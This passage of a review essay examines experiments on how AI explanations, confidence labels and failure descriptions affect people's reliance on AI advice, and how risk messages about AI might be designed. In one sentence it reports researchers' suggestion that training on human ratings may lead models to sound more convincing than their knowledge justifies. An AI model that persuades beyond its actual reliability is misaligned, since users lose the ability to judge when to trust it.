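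If people judge an explanation by its surface features, a longer one should convince them more even if it tells them nothing useful. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a second set of experiments, in which 179 people estimated the probability that a language model's answer was right. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had no reasoning, only a statement of about nine words such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]."

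People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with no reasoning. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two. Both scores are barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. One reason may be that the researchers varied the stated certainty independently of the model's confidence, so "I am sure" could accompany an answer with very low model confidence.

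People who read the models' ordinary explanations also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The model's internal confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then narrowed this gap by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" paired with low confidence and "I am sure" with high confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Prose can therefore carry information about errors if its wording depends on something that predicts errors, but ordinary explanations sound confident whether or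 not an error is likely.

Better estimates did not improve the participants' answers. The participants knew too little about the topics to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

Training may favour persuasive explanations. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings of their responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed responses. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may therefore learn to sound more convincing than their knowledge justifies, but they did not test this.

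### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". An explanation might strengthen this illusion by making a system feel familiar. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) proposes this illusion as the reason people relied too much on an AI they could question.

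In the experiment, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. A second group could also explore five types of explanation on a dashboard, including a ranking of influential features and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two more groups got the same explanations through a chat with menu buttons. In one of these groups, the chat also referred to the features the user had found important. The last group could type questions freely to an agent powered by GPT-4, which drew on the same explanations and replied in fluent prose.

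He and colleagues report how often each group agreed with the AI ($a$) and how often its final decisions were right ($q$). With two options and an AI that is right 70% of the time, these two numbers determine the share of wrong advice people accepted, $w = (0.3 + a - q)/0.6$, and from that the share of right advice they accepted. The last three columns come from this calculation and could be off by a point or two because of rounding.

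| Condition | Agreement | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 62% | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| Menu chat | 89% | 67% | 90% | 87% | 3 points |
| Menu chat with user's own criteria | 85% | 64% | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 63% | 87% | 93% | −6 points |

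Every kind of explanation made people accept right advice more often and increased their acceptance of wrong advice even more. The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the gaps of a few points between most groups may be noise. The result for the GPT-4 chat is harder to dismiss as noise. When people's first decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the control group kept their decision 57% of the time on average, compared with only 11% for the GPT-4 group.

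Lack of time is unlikely to explain why the GPT-4 group got no better at spotting errors. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the control group. Some of the extra time must have gone on typing and waiting for replies, but they still had far more contact with the explanations than people in most experiments.

The evidence for an illusion of understanding is mixed. People with the dashboard or a menu chat rated the system as easier to understand and predict than the control group did, but were no better at telling when it was wrong, which is roughly what the illusion would look like. However, the GPT-4 group, which relied on wrong advice most, did not rate the system significantly higher than the control group did. This group was also worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that mattered most to the model. Its members may have been persuaded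 by fluent prose without feeling that they understood the system better. He and colleagues inferred the illusion from the overall pattern and did not measure it. A direct test would compare how well each person thinks they can predict the AI's decisions with how well they can.

A smaller study by Kim and colleagues shows one way people can wrongly believe they understand a system. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its explanations. Nine treated the explanations as at least partly an account of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. Someone who mistakes a justification for a faithful explanation may believe they have seen how the system works, and so where it could go wrong, when they have seen only an argument for its answer.

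### Responsibility shifted to the machine

People tend to think harder about a decision when they expect to answer for it. If an explanation makes an AI seem like a colleague with reasons of its own, users may leave more of the responsibility to it and check it less. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, *Decision Support Systems*, 2026) tested this mechanism alongside trust in the AI's competence.

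In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they thought it was for the outcome.

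Matschak and colleagues found that perceived transparency had competing effects on how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. On the scale of their statistical model, greater perceived transparency directly reduced these mistakes by 0.255. But people who found the AI more transparent also saw it as more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs went with more mistakes, adding 0.211 and 0.217. The net effect was an increase of 0.173. Neither belief had a significant effect on switches from a wrong answer to right advice.

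This is suggestive, but the experiment does not establish that explanations cause these effects. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they only measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility, and did so after the task. Someone who had deferred to the AI all along might well say afterwards that it was competent and responsible. The beneficial direct effect is also fragile, because it appeared only when the model adjusted for the other two beliefs, which overlap heavily with perceived transparency. Without that adjustment, perceived transparency went with slightly more mistakes.

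The explanations had little measurable effect on behaviour. The published correlations imply that people who saw them gave up a right answer for wrong advice an average of about 0.3 more times over the twelve cars, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the three beliefs, responsibility had the strongest link with these mistakes, so it deserves a better test. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs. An experiment that gave this reminder to a random half of participants would show whether responsibility causes overreliance.

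### Two meta-analyses

Single experiments can mislead, especially when the researchers choose unusual questions or make the AI wrong half the time. Two meta-analyses test parts of the sceptical view by pooling results from many studies.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI. They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which they call moderate in their abstract and weak in their results section. A correlation of this size is usually taken to mean that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If so, explanations raise trust, but the common worry that they produce blind faith is overstated.

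The average may also combine trust's correlation with seeing an explanation and its correlation with how transparent people think the AI is. In the car experiment, the first was only 0.10 and the second was 0.77. Atf and Lewis required studies to report statistics such as the reliability of their scales, so many of the 90 probably compared one questionnaire score with another. Such a correlation may show only that people who like a system rate it highly on everything. Atf and Lewis also did not consider whether the systems deserved trust.

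*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses performance in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations from the AI nor the participants' expertise made a significant difference to either comparison.

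The near-zero average fits the sceptics' claim that explanations add little, but it is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many experiments. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues used to compare results with and without explanations also differed in task, participants and type of AI, and their results varied enormously. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment, but they had too few studies to test this. They also did not separate explanations that let users check an answer from those that did not. The average could therefore include some explanations that help and others that harm.

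### When the system is usually right

Someone can accept all of this and still recommend explanations. If a system is right most of the time, an explanation that makes people accept more of its answers will improve their decisions on average, even if it persuades them for bad reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real chatbots are far more accurate than Theta, which was right 50% of the time, and note that leaving out explanations can lower overall accuracy when a model is much more accurate than its users.

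How good the trade is depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a system is right with probability $p$, and an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by $r$ and of wrong answers by $w$. If accepting a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much as rejecting a right one, the explanation is worthwhile when

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,w\,c.$$

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the figures from Kim and colleagues give a limit for $c$ of about 22 without sources and about 7 with them. On this estimate, explanations would do more good than harm for trivia, but not where a wrong answer can do serious damage. The estimate is rough, because people might respond differently to a system that is rarely wrong.

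Higher acceptance doesn't always improve accuracy as much as expected, either. In the loan experiment, the GPT-4 chat raised agreement with the AI by 15 points. If agreement had risen equally for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have gone up by 6 points, since the AI was right 70% of the time. It went up by 1 point, because extra acceptance of wrong advice cancelled most of the benefit.

If all an explanation does is make people accept more answers, it would also be simpler and more effective to let the AI decide. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time. At the acceptance rates in Theta's best condition for such a system, which gave both explanations and sources, people would be right only about 74% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues found more generally that when an AI was better than people at a task, people did better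 with its help than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

The reply is therefore a good defence of using explanations to get people to use an accurate system. It doesn't show that explanations teach anyone about the system's risks, which can matter even when errors are very rare. If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, the limit on $c$ is $p/(1-p)$, which is 99 for a system that is right 99% of the time. For an app that tells people their moles are harmless, $c$ compares a missed melanoma with an unnecessary visit to the doctor, and many patients would make more than 99 unnecessary visits to avoid one missed melanoma.

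## The view that risk messages should start from what users believe

If explanations of single outputs teach people little about an AI system's risks, developers could state the risks directly. Many chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes. But a user who already knows this learns nothing from the notice, and a user who thinks the chatbot looks up every medical answer in a database may assume the notice applies only to other topics. Some risk communication researchers therefore hold that the writer of a warning should first study its readers' mental models, meaning their beliefs about how the hazard works.

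The best-known method of this kind is the mental models approach, which Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed in the early 1990s. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues argue in *Our Mental Models Approach* (2001) that a message should cover what people need to know but don't already know. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, have colleagues approve the draft, and may then blame the audience if the message fails.

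### The five steps, applied to household radon

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. People can't see or smell it, but a home kit can detect it and householders can reduce it. Bostrom (1994) reports in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management* that in 1987 experts ranked indoor radon at the top of 31 environmental problems in a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Polls of the public put it at or near the bottom of a list of 25.

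The approach begins with experts drawing an influence diagram, which shows the factors that determine the harm and links them with arrows. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. For radon, arrows might run from the soil under a house to the level of gas indoors, and from that level to the residents' chance of lung cancer. Another arrow would run from smoking to the chance of cancer.

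Researchers then interview people one at a time. To avoid suggesting answers, they start with an open request: "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." They go on to ask more specific questions about exposure, health effects and remedies, and they compare each statement with the diagram. In the radon interviews, 63% of people said that radon causes cancer, but only 21% named lung cancer, and 29% thought it causes breast cancer. Half didn't mention ways of reducing radon even when the interviewer prompted them.

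Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023) explain in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* that people also tended to think of radon as a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste, when it is fairly easy to deal with. Someone who thinks radon is permanent might see no point in testing, because they would take a bad result to mean the house was ruined. But radon decays within days, so the level falls once less gas gets in.

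The comparison can also correct the experts. In Kenya, farmers rejected a chemical dip that would have disinfected poultry carcasses and reduced food poisoning. The experts learned from interviews that consumers didn't want to buy the treated meat because they feared the chemical. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend adding factors like this to the experts' diagram.

Long interviews are impractical with a large sample, so the third step is a survey to measure how common each belief is. The radon survey mixed true statements with errors from the interviews, such as the belief that some radon comes from rotting garbage. Respondents chose from "true", "maybe true", "don't know", "maybe false" and "false", which let the researchers distinguish a firm misconception from a guess.

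The fourth step is to write the message. Granger Morgan and colleagues note in *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, another chapter of their book, that interviews and surveys typically reveal many more errors and gaps than a short message can cover. Writers should address those that affect a decision. A householder who thinks that radon harms plants can still decide sensibly whether to test for it, but one who thinks that a contaminated house stays contaminated may not.

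Finally, the researchers test the draft, revise it and test it again. They may ask people to think aloud as they read, use the information to solve a problem or take a quiz. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for this testing. Bostrom describes a handbook in which three leading specialists labelled 14 examples of risk comparisons, from "very acceptable" to "very unacceptable". When Roth and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge the same examples, they found no correlation between the groups' judgements and the specialists' labels.

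### What the tests of radon messages found

Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, compared three radon brochures, two of which they had designed with the mental models approach. Undergraduates who read the new brochures did better on knowledge tests than those who read an existing one. A companion paper, *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994), compared the content of the new brochures with that of other brochures. The new ones covered about as much but were better structured, by the team's own criteria.

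People can know facts about radon and still misjudge their own risk. A technical report, *Communicating radon risk effectively*, describes a stricter test with a panel of 2,300 homeowners. Each received one of six explanations: four experimental booklets, the EPA's guide or a one-page fact sheet. The researchers measured how much people learned and whether their perceived risk matched the radon level in their own home, a form of calibration. The fact sheet did poorly on every measure. Johnson and Fisher (1989), in *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment*, found that the apparent effects of radon information depended on which test of risk perception they used.

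A more recent experiment shows that a message can change one belief about a risk but not another. In *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2023), researchers gave information about radon to people from a nationally representative sample of 1,700 adults. The information strengthened people's belief that exposure would have bad consequences but didn't change how likely they thought they were to be exposed. An AI warning could fail in the same way if readers accept that chatbots give some people dangerous advice but assume that the answers they get themselves are safe.

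### An illustration: asking a chatbot about a medicine

An invented case shows how the steps might work for AI. A man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has a sore knee and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. He doesn't mention the warfarin, so the chatbot replies that ibuprofen is safe for most adults, which is true but dangerous for him to act on.

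A small influence diagram for this hazard might contain the following arrows.

| Factor | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Details in the question, such as other medicines and illnesses | Whether the answer is right for this person |
| Quality of the medical information the chatbot draws on | Whether the answer is right for this person |
| Whether the answer is right for this person | What the person takes |
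| Whether a pharmacist checks the plan | What the person takes |
| What the person takes | Chance and severity of harm |
| The person's general health | Chance and severity of harm |

Suppose interviews reveal that some people leave out details about themselves because they wrongly assume the chatbot would ask about anything else that mattered. They need a message such as "The chatbot may answer without asking what else you take. List all your medicines first."

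Others think an answer that gives a medical reason must come from a reliable source. Kim and colleagues saw a related mistake in ChatGPT users, who took its justifications for faithful explanations of how it produced its answers. People who trust an answer because it comes with reasons need a different message: "A chatbot can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Ask a pharmacist before you combine medicines."

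Each message corrects only one of the two misconceptions. A man who lists all his medicines may still accept a wrong answer because the chatbot explains it well. If there is room for only one message, a survey would show which belief is more common and so which message matters more. The usual notice that chatbots can make mistakes corrects neither belief.

To test the messages, researchers could randomly assign people to read them, the usual notice or nothing. Each participant would then play a patient with a list of medicines and ask a chatbot several questions, some of which it would answer wrongly. The researchers would record whether participants mention the relevant medicines, which answers they accept and when they choose to ask a pharmacist. A quiz alone would not be enough, because people can remember advice without following it.

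Suppose readers of the usual notice accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so their discrimination is 20 points. If readers of the new messages accept 75% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, their discrimination is 40 points, and they have learned something about which answers to doubt. If they instead accept 55% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, they avoid just as many wrong answers, but their discrimination is still 20 points and they have only become warier. The same distinction matters for a 2026 experiment that gave people risk cards about AI.

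### Few studies have tested the finished message

Researchers have often used the mental models approach, but there is little evidence that its messages work better than others. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in February 2014, found more than 100 papers that applied the approach. Only 12 developed and tested a message. In 90 others, researchers carried out some of the early steps but did not report a finished message.

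The reviewers conclude that all 12 studies found a benefit on at least some measures. Eleven measured knowledge, and most of these found a significant improvement. But only eight of the 12 compared the message with a control, and only five reported random assignment. The table shows the results of those five.

| Topic and year | Message | Compared with | Knowledge | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
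| Radon, 1994 | Brochures | Existing brochure; unrelated task | Better | More favourable comments |
| Sexually transmitted disease, 2004 | Video | Book; brochure | No difference | Fewer infections |
| Transplants from animals, 2009 | Text, graphics or both | Each other | Depended on format | Ease of reading unaffected |
| Mobile phone masts, 2011 | Booklet | Unrelated text; newspaper article | Better | Choice of mast sites better informed |
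| Contraception, 2012 | Brochure | Another brochure | No difference | No difference in attitudes or intentions |

The last row doesn't fit the claim that every study found a benefit over the control. Women who read the contraception brochure learned from it, but no more than women who read the alternative. The transplant study can't show whether the approach works, because it only compared formats of the same message. That leaves four randomised comparisons with an alternative, and the new message improved knowledge more in two of them.

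The participants in the disease study were adolescent girls in US cities. At the six-month follow-up, those who had seen the control materials were twice as likely to have an infection as those who had watched the video. The two groups did equally well on the knowledge tests, so a quiz would not have shown the benefit. However, the researchers had written the control book to contain the same information as the video, so the advantage may come from the video format rather than from how they chose the content.

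Researchers who write both a message and the quiz on it can also favour their own message unintentionally, since they naturally ask about what it covers. At least one of the approach's founders was an author on seven of the 12 studies, although the reviewers saw no sign that these studies reported more positive results than the rest. The reviewers also warn that journals may have published the successes and not the failures. The evidence supports the claim that people learn from these messages, but it doesn't establish that a careful writer who skipped the interviews would have done worse.

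### What people believe about AI

To apply the approach to AI, researchers would need to know what users think makes a system fail. Surveys of attitudes provide only some of this information. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios for the future of AI. Participants judged how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall. The two groups shared some views and differed on others.

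Ratings like these can show that people disagree with experts but not why. Suppose two people rate self-driving cars as equally risky, one because he fears hackers and the other because she thinks the cameras fail in heavy rain. They have different mental models, so they would need different messages.

A favourable attitude to AI doesn't show that someone is unaware of the risks, either. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a related study of about 1,100 people in Germany, found that perceived risk made people feel more negative about AI, but perceived benefit had a stronger positive effect. Someone may understand a risk well and accept it for the benefit.

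Users' complaints come closer to showing how they think chatbots fail. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used a language model to find reports of risks and sort them into the seven categories of a US government framework. Of roughly 32,000 reports, 58.39% concerned validity and reliability, including invented facts, inconsistent performance and misread requests. Another 6.39% concerned safety, and only 1.23%, or about 400 reports, concerned explainability, such as complaints that a chatbot's reasoning was opaque.

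The 1.23% figure for explainability doesn't include every complaint about a lack of clarity. A separate category, accountability and transparency, made up 16.35% of reports and included confusing design and human-like language that misleads users about what a chatbot is. So users complained more often about a lack of clarity in general than about hidden reasoning. The explainability figure is also uncertain because the category is rare. Li and colleagues checked the language model's sorting against 200 entries that people had labelled, and it was right 87% of the time. At a rate of 1.23%, a sample of 200 would contain only two or three reports about explainability, too few to show how accurately the model sorts them.

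More importantly, people can only report problems they notice. A user who gets a wrong answer may find out when the answer fails, but a user misled by a plausible explanation has no reason to complain about opacity. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that performance failures are immediate and visible, while harms from poor explainability are often subtle. Reddit's users also don't represent everyone who uses chatbots. The low figure is therefore evidence of what bothers users, but weak evidence of how much harm opacity causes.

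Still, the reports suggest that many users already know chatbots make mistakes, so a general notice would add little for them. Some users don't seem to have a good idea of when the mistakes happen. One compared using ChatGPT to throwing something into the trash from a distance, which sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Someone who sees errors as largely a matter of luck would sensibly try again, and may never learn that leaving out a crucial detail makes an error much more likely.

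Another user reported a more specific failure, in which ChatGPT suggested turning off a browser security feature across a whole website without mentioning the danger. The user recognised the problem, but someone with less technical knowledge might not have. Researchers could use interviews to find out which users would spot such an omission and what the others assume when a chatbot mentions no risk. They could draw questions from Li and colleagues' data, but the data can't replace the interviews, because people post complaints rather than full accounts of how they think a chatbot works.

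### Informing people and mobilising them

A warning can also aim to make people act, and this aim may conflict with calibration. Bostrom distinguishes advocacy, which encourages a particular belief or behaviour, from decision support, which gives people enough information to decide according to their own values. For example, the 1986 edition of the EPA's radon guide set out to help readers understand the problem and decide whether they needed to act, while the 1992 edition aimed to encourage risk reduction and said that homes should be tested. The mental models approach is a form of decision support, and Kara Morgan and Fischhoff insist that it should not manipulate people's choices.

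Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about human extinction have failed to produce a movement for it. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

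The experiment shows which of these 18 messages people preferred. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether anyone then signed a petition or contacted a politician, and the method can't show whether even the most popular theme would move many people to do so. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants learned anything. People may find a message about extinction less compelling because they think extinction is unlikely, because the subject upsets them or because the message is badly written.

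This approach conflicts most clearly with informing people in its use of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Bostrom lists this heuristic among the biases that distort people's estimates of risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using it. They suggest that vivid stories of harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, can raise public concern "regardless of how common they may be", though they acknowledge that such stories can make people think an outcome is more common than it is.

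This drawback may be acceptable in a campaign. A rare harm can justify regulation if it is serious enough, and a true story can draw attention to a problem when statistics would not. But a parent who has heard only the story still doesn't know how often such harm occurs, which children are most at risk or what to do if their own child confides in a chatbot. If most readers end up overestimating how often the harm occurs, the message has failed to inform them, even if it succeeds politically.

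The two aims can sometimes support each other. According to Bostrom, messages change behaviour most effectively when they convey both a threat and a way to control it. Both an advocate and an educator would want to supply the knowledge of remedies that was missing in the radon interviews.

### Expert disagreement and fast-changing systems

The mental models approach assumes that experts have a more accurate picture of the hazard than the public does. That is reasonable for radon, but AI experts disagree about how serious many of the hazards are, and sometimes about whether they exist. Critics can therefore ask which experts' influence diagram the public's beliefs should be compared with.

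The difficulty is smaller for a single decision than for AI as a whole. Two experts can disagree about whether AI threatens humanity and still agree that a chatbot may give dangerous advice if the user doesn't mention taking warfarin. They may also agree on the arrows in a diagram but not on the numbers. A message can then give a range or more than one estimate, which Bostrom mentions as a way to convey uncertainty.

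For hazards such as AI systems escaping human control, experts disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram. Researchers then have no agreed standard for calling a belief a misconception or for scoring true-or-false quizzes. They could still draw a diagram for each school of thought and test whether people understand the reasons on each side, but they could no longer measure success by how closely the public's beliefs match the experts'.

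A more practical problem is that chatbots change quickly. A message about radon can stay accurate for decades, but a new version of a chatbot may remove an old weakness or add a new one before researchers finish their interviews. Even Li and colleagues' data, which end in June 2025, mostly cover models that are now out of date.

Researchers have found ways to save time. *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science* cites advice that 10 to 15 people with varied backgrounds are enough for the interviews. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* used questionnaires instead of interviews because the participants had little time. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) adapts the approach to emerging technologies. Automated sorting of complaints, as in the Reddit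 study, could also alert researchers to new failures between rounds of interviews.

Testing is the worst step to skip to save time, because it is the only one that shows whether the message works. Most published studies leave it out. A small test of a simple message would be more useful than a detailed description of users' beliefs that never leads to a message.

Writers can also put the facts that last longer in the main message and keep the rest separate. The advice to mention all one's medicines will probably stay useful through many updates, although this could change if chatbots gain access to people's medical records. Figures on how often a chatbot gets medical questions wrong go out of date much faster, and someone has to measure them again for each new version.

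## The view that users should be shown where and how often a system fails

Explanations usually leave users to guess which of a system's answers are likely to be wrong, and how often. Some researchers would instead show users the system's record of failures, which can provide this information but takes repeated work to measure. Similarly, a patient can judge a surgeon by asking how many similar operations went wrong, without learning how to operate.

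A record of a model's failures doesn't require users to check anything, so it also helps with decisions that nobody can verify at the time. A lender, for instance, can count how many borrowers approved by a model later defaulted. Faithfulness isn't an issue either, because a record doesn't describe what caused the model's output.

But an overall accuracy figure is not enough. Ana, in the earlier example, knew that her system was right 80% of the time and still accepted right and wrong outputs equally often. To do better, she would need to know where its failures are concentrated.

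### Behaviour descriptions

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) proposed giving users "behaviour descriptions", which state how a system performs on a recognisable group of cases. Their examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. They recommend short descriptions that help the user decide whether and how to override the AI. They also recommend describing only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore messages that appear constantly.

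Describing a known failure to users can protect them until developers can fix it. Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing it may be difficult, because retraining a model to remove one failure can cause others and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find.

They tested the idea on 225 online workers in the United States, who labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone. Others had a simulated AI and heard that it was 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw a description of its behaviour on 10 of the 30 cases. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 cases without a description. Of the 10 with one, it was right on only 40% of one group of five and 20% of the other. In the review task, it did badly on very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

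The descriptions contained a lot of information about the AI's errors. Someone who accepted its answer in every ordinary case and rejected it in every flagged one would accept 19 of its 22 right answers and only 1 of its 8 wrong ones. That is a discrimination of 74 points, well above Ben's 50.

The participants gained much less than this. On reviews, those with descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% interval 6 to 22), and on birds they were about 8 points more accurate (0 to 16). There was no reliable difference on satellite images, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. But these comparisons combine the benefit of the descriptions with that of having an AI at all. People with descriptions did not do significantly better overall than people with only the AI in any of the three tasks. Each group had about 25 people,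 so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from how people identified two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer were less accurate on these birds than people working alone, and the descriptions removed this disadvantage. In the review task, the descriptions made no measurable difference on the flagged cases. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. Perhaps the description should have recommended reversing the AI's answer, since a review could only be genuine or fake, and reversing it on all ten flagged reviews would have given the right answer on seven.

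Cabrera and colleagues also report that people relied on the AI more on unflagged cases when other cases carried warnings, although their tests did not firmly establish this increase. The extra reliance was appropriate in the experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the unflagged cases. A real developer's list of failures will be incomplete, and users may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. An experiment that left one weak spot off the list would show how much harm this false reassurance does.

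The descriptions had no significant effect on ratings of trust or helpfulness, so a researcher who had used only a questionnaire would have missed the improvement on woodpeckers.

Chatbot users face the added difficulty of deciding which group their question belongs to, so even an accurate description of a group can mislead them about borderline cases. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned about patterns in a language model's failures and then predicted where it would fail. One lesson was that the model tends to succeed on sociology-related questions. Before the lessons, people predicted failure on 16 questions that asked for moral judgements about short scenarios. Afterwards, they predicted failure on only three of the 16, possibly because they took the others for sociology questions.

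### Confidence in single answers

A confidence score avoids this difficulty because the system attaches it to each answer, so the user doesn't have to sort anything. In Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI got half of the puzzles right, whereas people in a pilot study got about 26% right.

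The share of right answers rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice (95% interval 18 to 23) when the confidence was well calibrated, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when it was miscalibrated.

These figures depend on an unusual definition. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. But if a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about ten should be wrong, and this definition would count all ten as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compares labels that always matched whether the AI was right with labels that never did. Even a good real confidence score would produce some of each, so its benefit would probably be smaller than 20 points.

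Participants could not have known which labels to believe. Each person saw both accurate and misleading labels, and of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way on eight. People followed the labels even though, over the whole session, the labels were barely more informative than a coin toss.

Misleading confidence labels harmed people mainly by making them reject good advice. People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the AI offered the right one with low confidence. Confident wrong advice was less harmful, because most people who started with the right answer kept it. A developer who adds doubt to every answer as a precaution could therefore make users worse off.

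People also rated the advice as more useful when the AI's confidence was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Whether the confidence was calibrated made much less difference (2.21 and 2.09). A company that relied on such ratings would have a reason to make its system sound confident.

The experiment has two other limitations. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with calibrated labels may have differed in other ways from those with miscalibrated ones. And there was no group without labels, so the results can't show that confidence labels are better than none.

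### Learning from a series of cases

Users might learn a system's record by using it. Ventura and colleagues examined this in their skin-lesion experiment, along with the effect of telling people about the system's limitations beforehand. Their 418 participants received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions;
- two examples in which the AI was confident;
- two examples in which it was not;
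- one example of each;
- one example of each, plus a disclosure that blurring, rotating or brightening a photo could change the result a lot.

Each person then judged one of five sets of 15 cases, always with the same panel of scores and saliency map.

The disclosure had a small effect. Compared with the introduction without examples, it changed people's judgements of individual cases, but it had no reliable effect on their trust questionnaire scores once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. It made no difference whether the examples showed a confident or an unconfident AI. People learned from the disclosure that a blurred photo could mislead the AI, but not which of the 15 predictions were fragile, so it gave them little help with any particular case.

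Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and the system's performance, such as the share of correct predictions in the set they saw. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in this gap for case-by-case ratings, while the set of cases people happened to see explained 31 to 33%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that hands-on experience influenced people most.

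The larger figure may partly reflect differences between the sets of cases, which can change calibration without changing people's judgements. Suppose two people both rate the system at 70 out of 100, one after seeing a set in which 87% of predictions were right and the other after seeing a set in which 60% were. The first is off by 17 points and the second by 10, although neither has learned anything from the cases. When Ventura and colleagues analysed the ratings themselves, the set of cases explained only 6 to 7% of the variation. People did respond to what they saw, but much less than the figure of 31 to 33% suggests.

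Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence against improvement, since they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. If people didn't improve, it may be because they never learned the true diagnoses. Someone who uses such an app at home likewise gets no confirmation when it classifies a mole as harmless.

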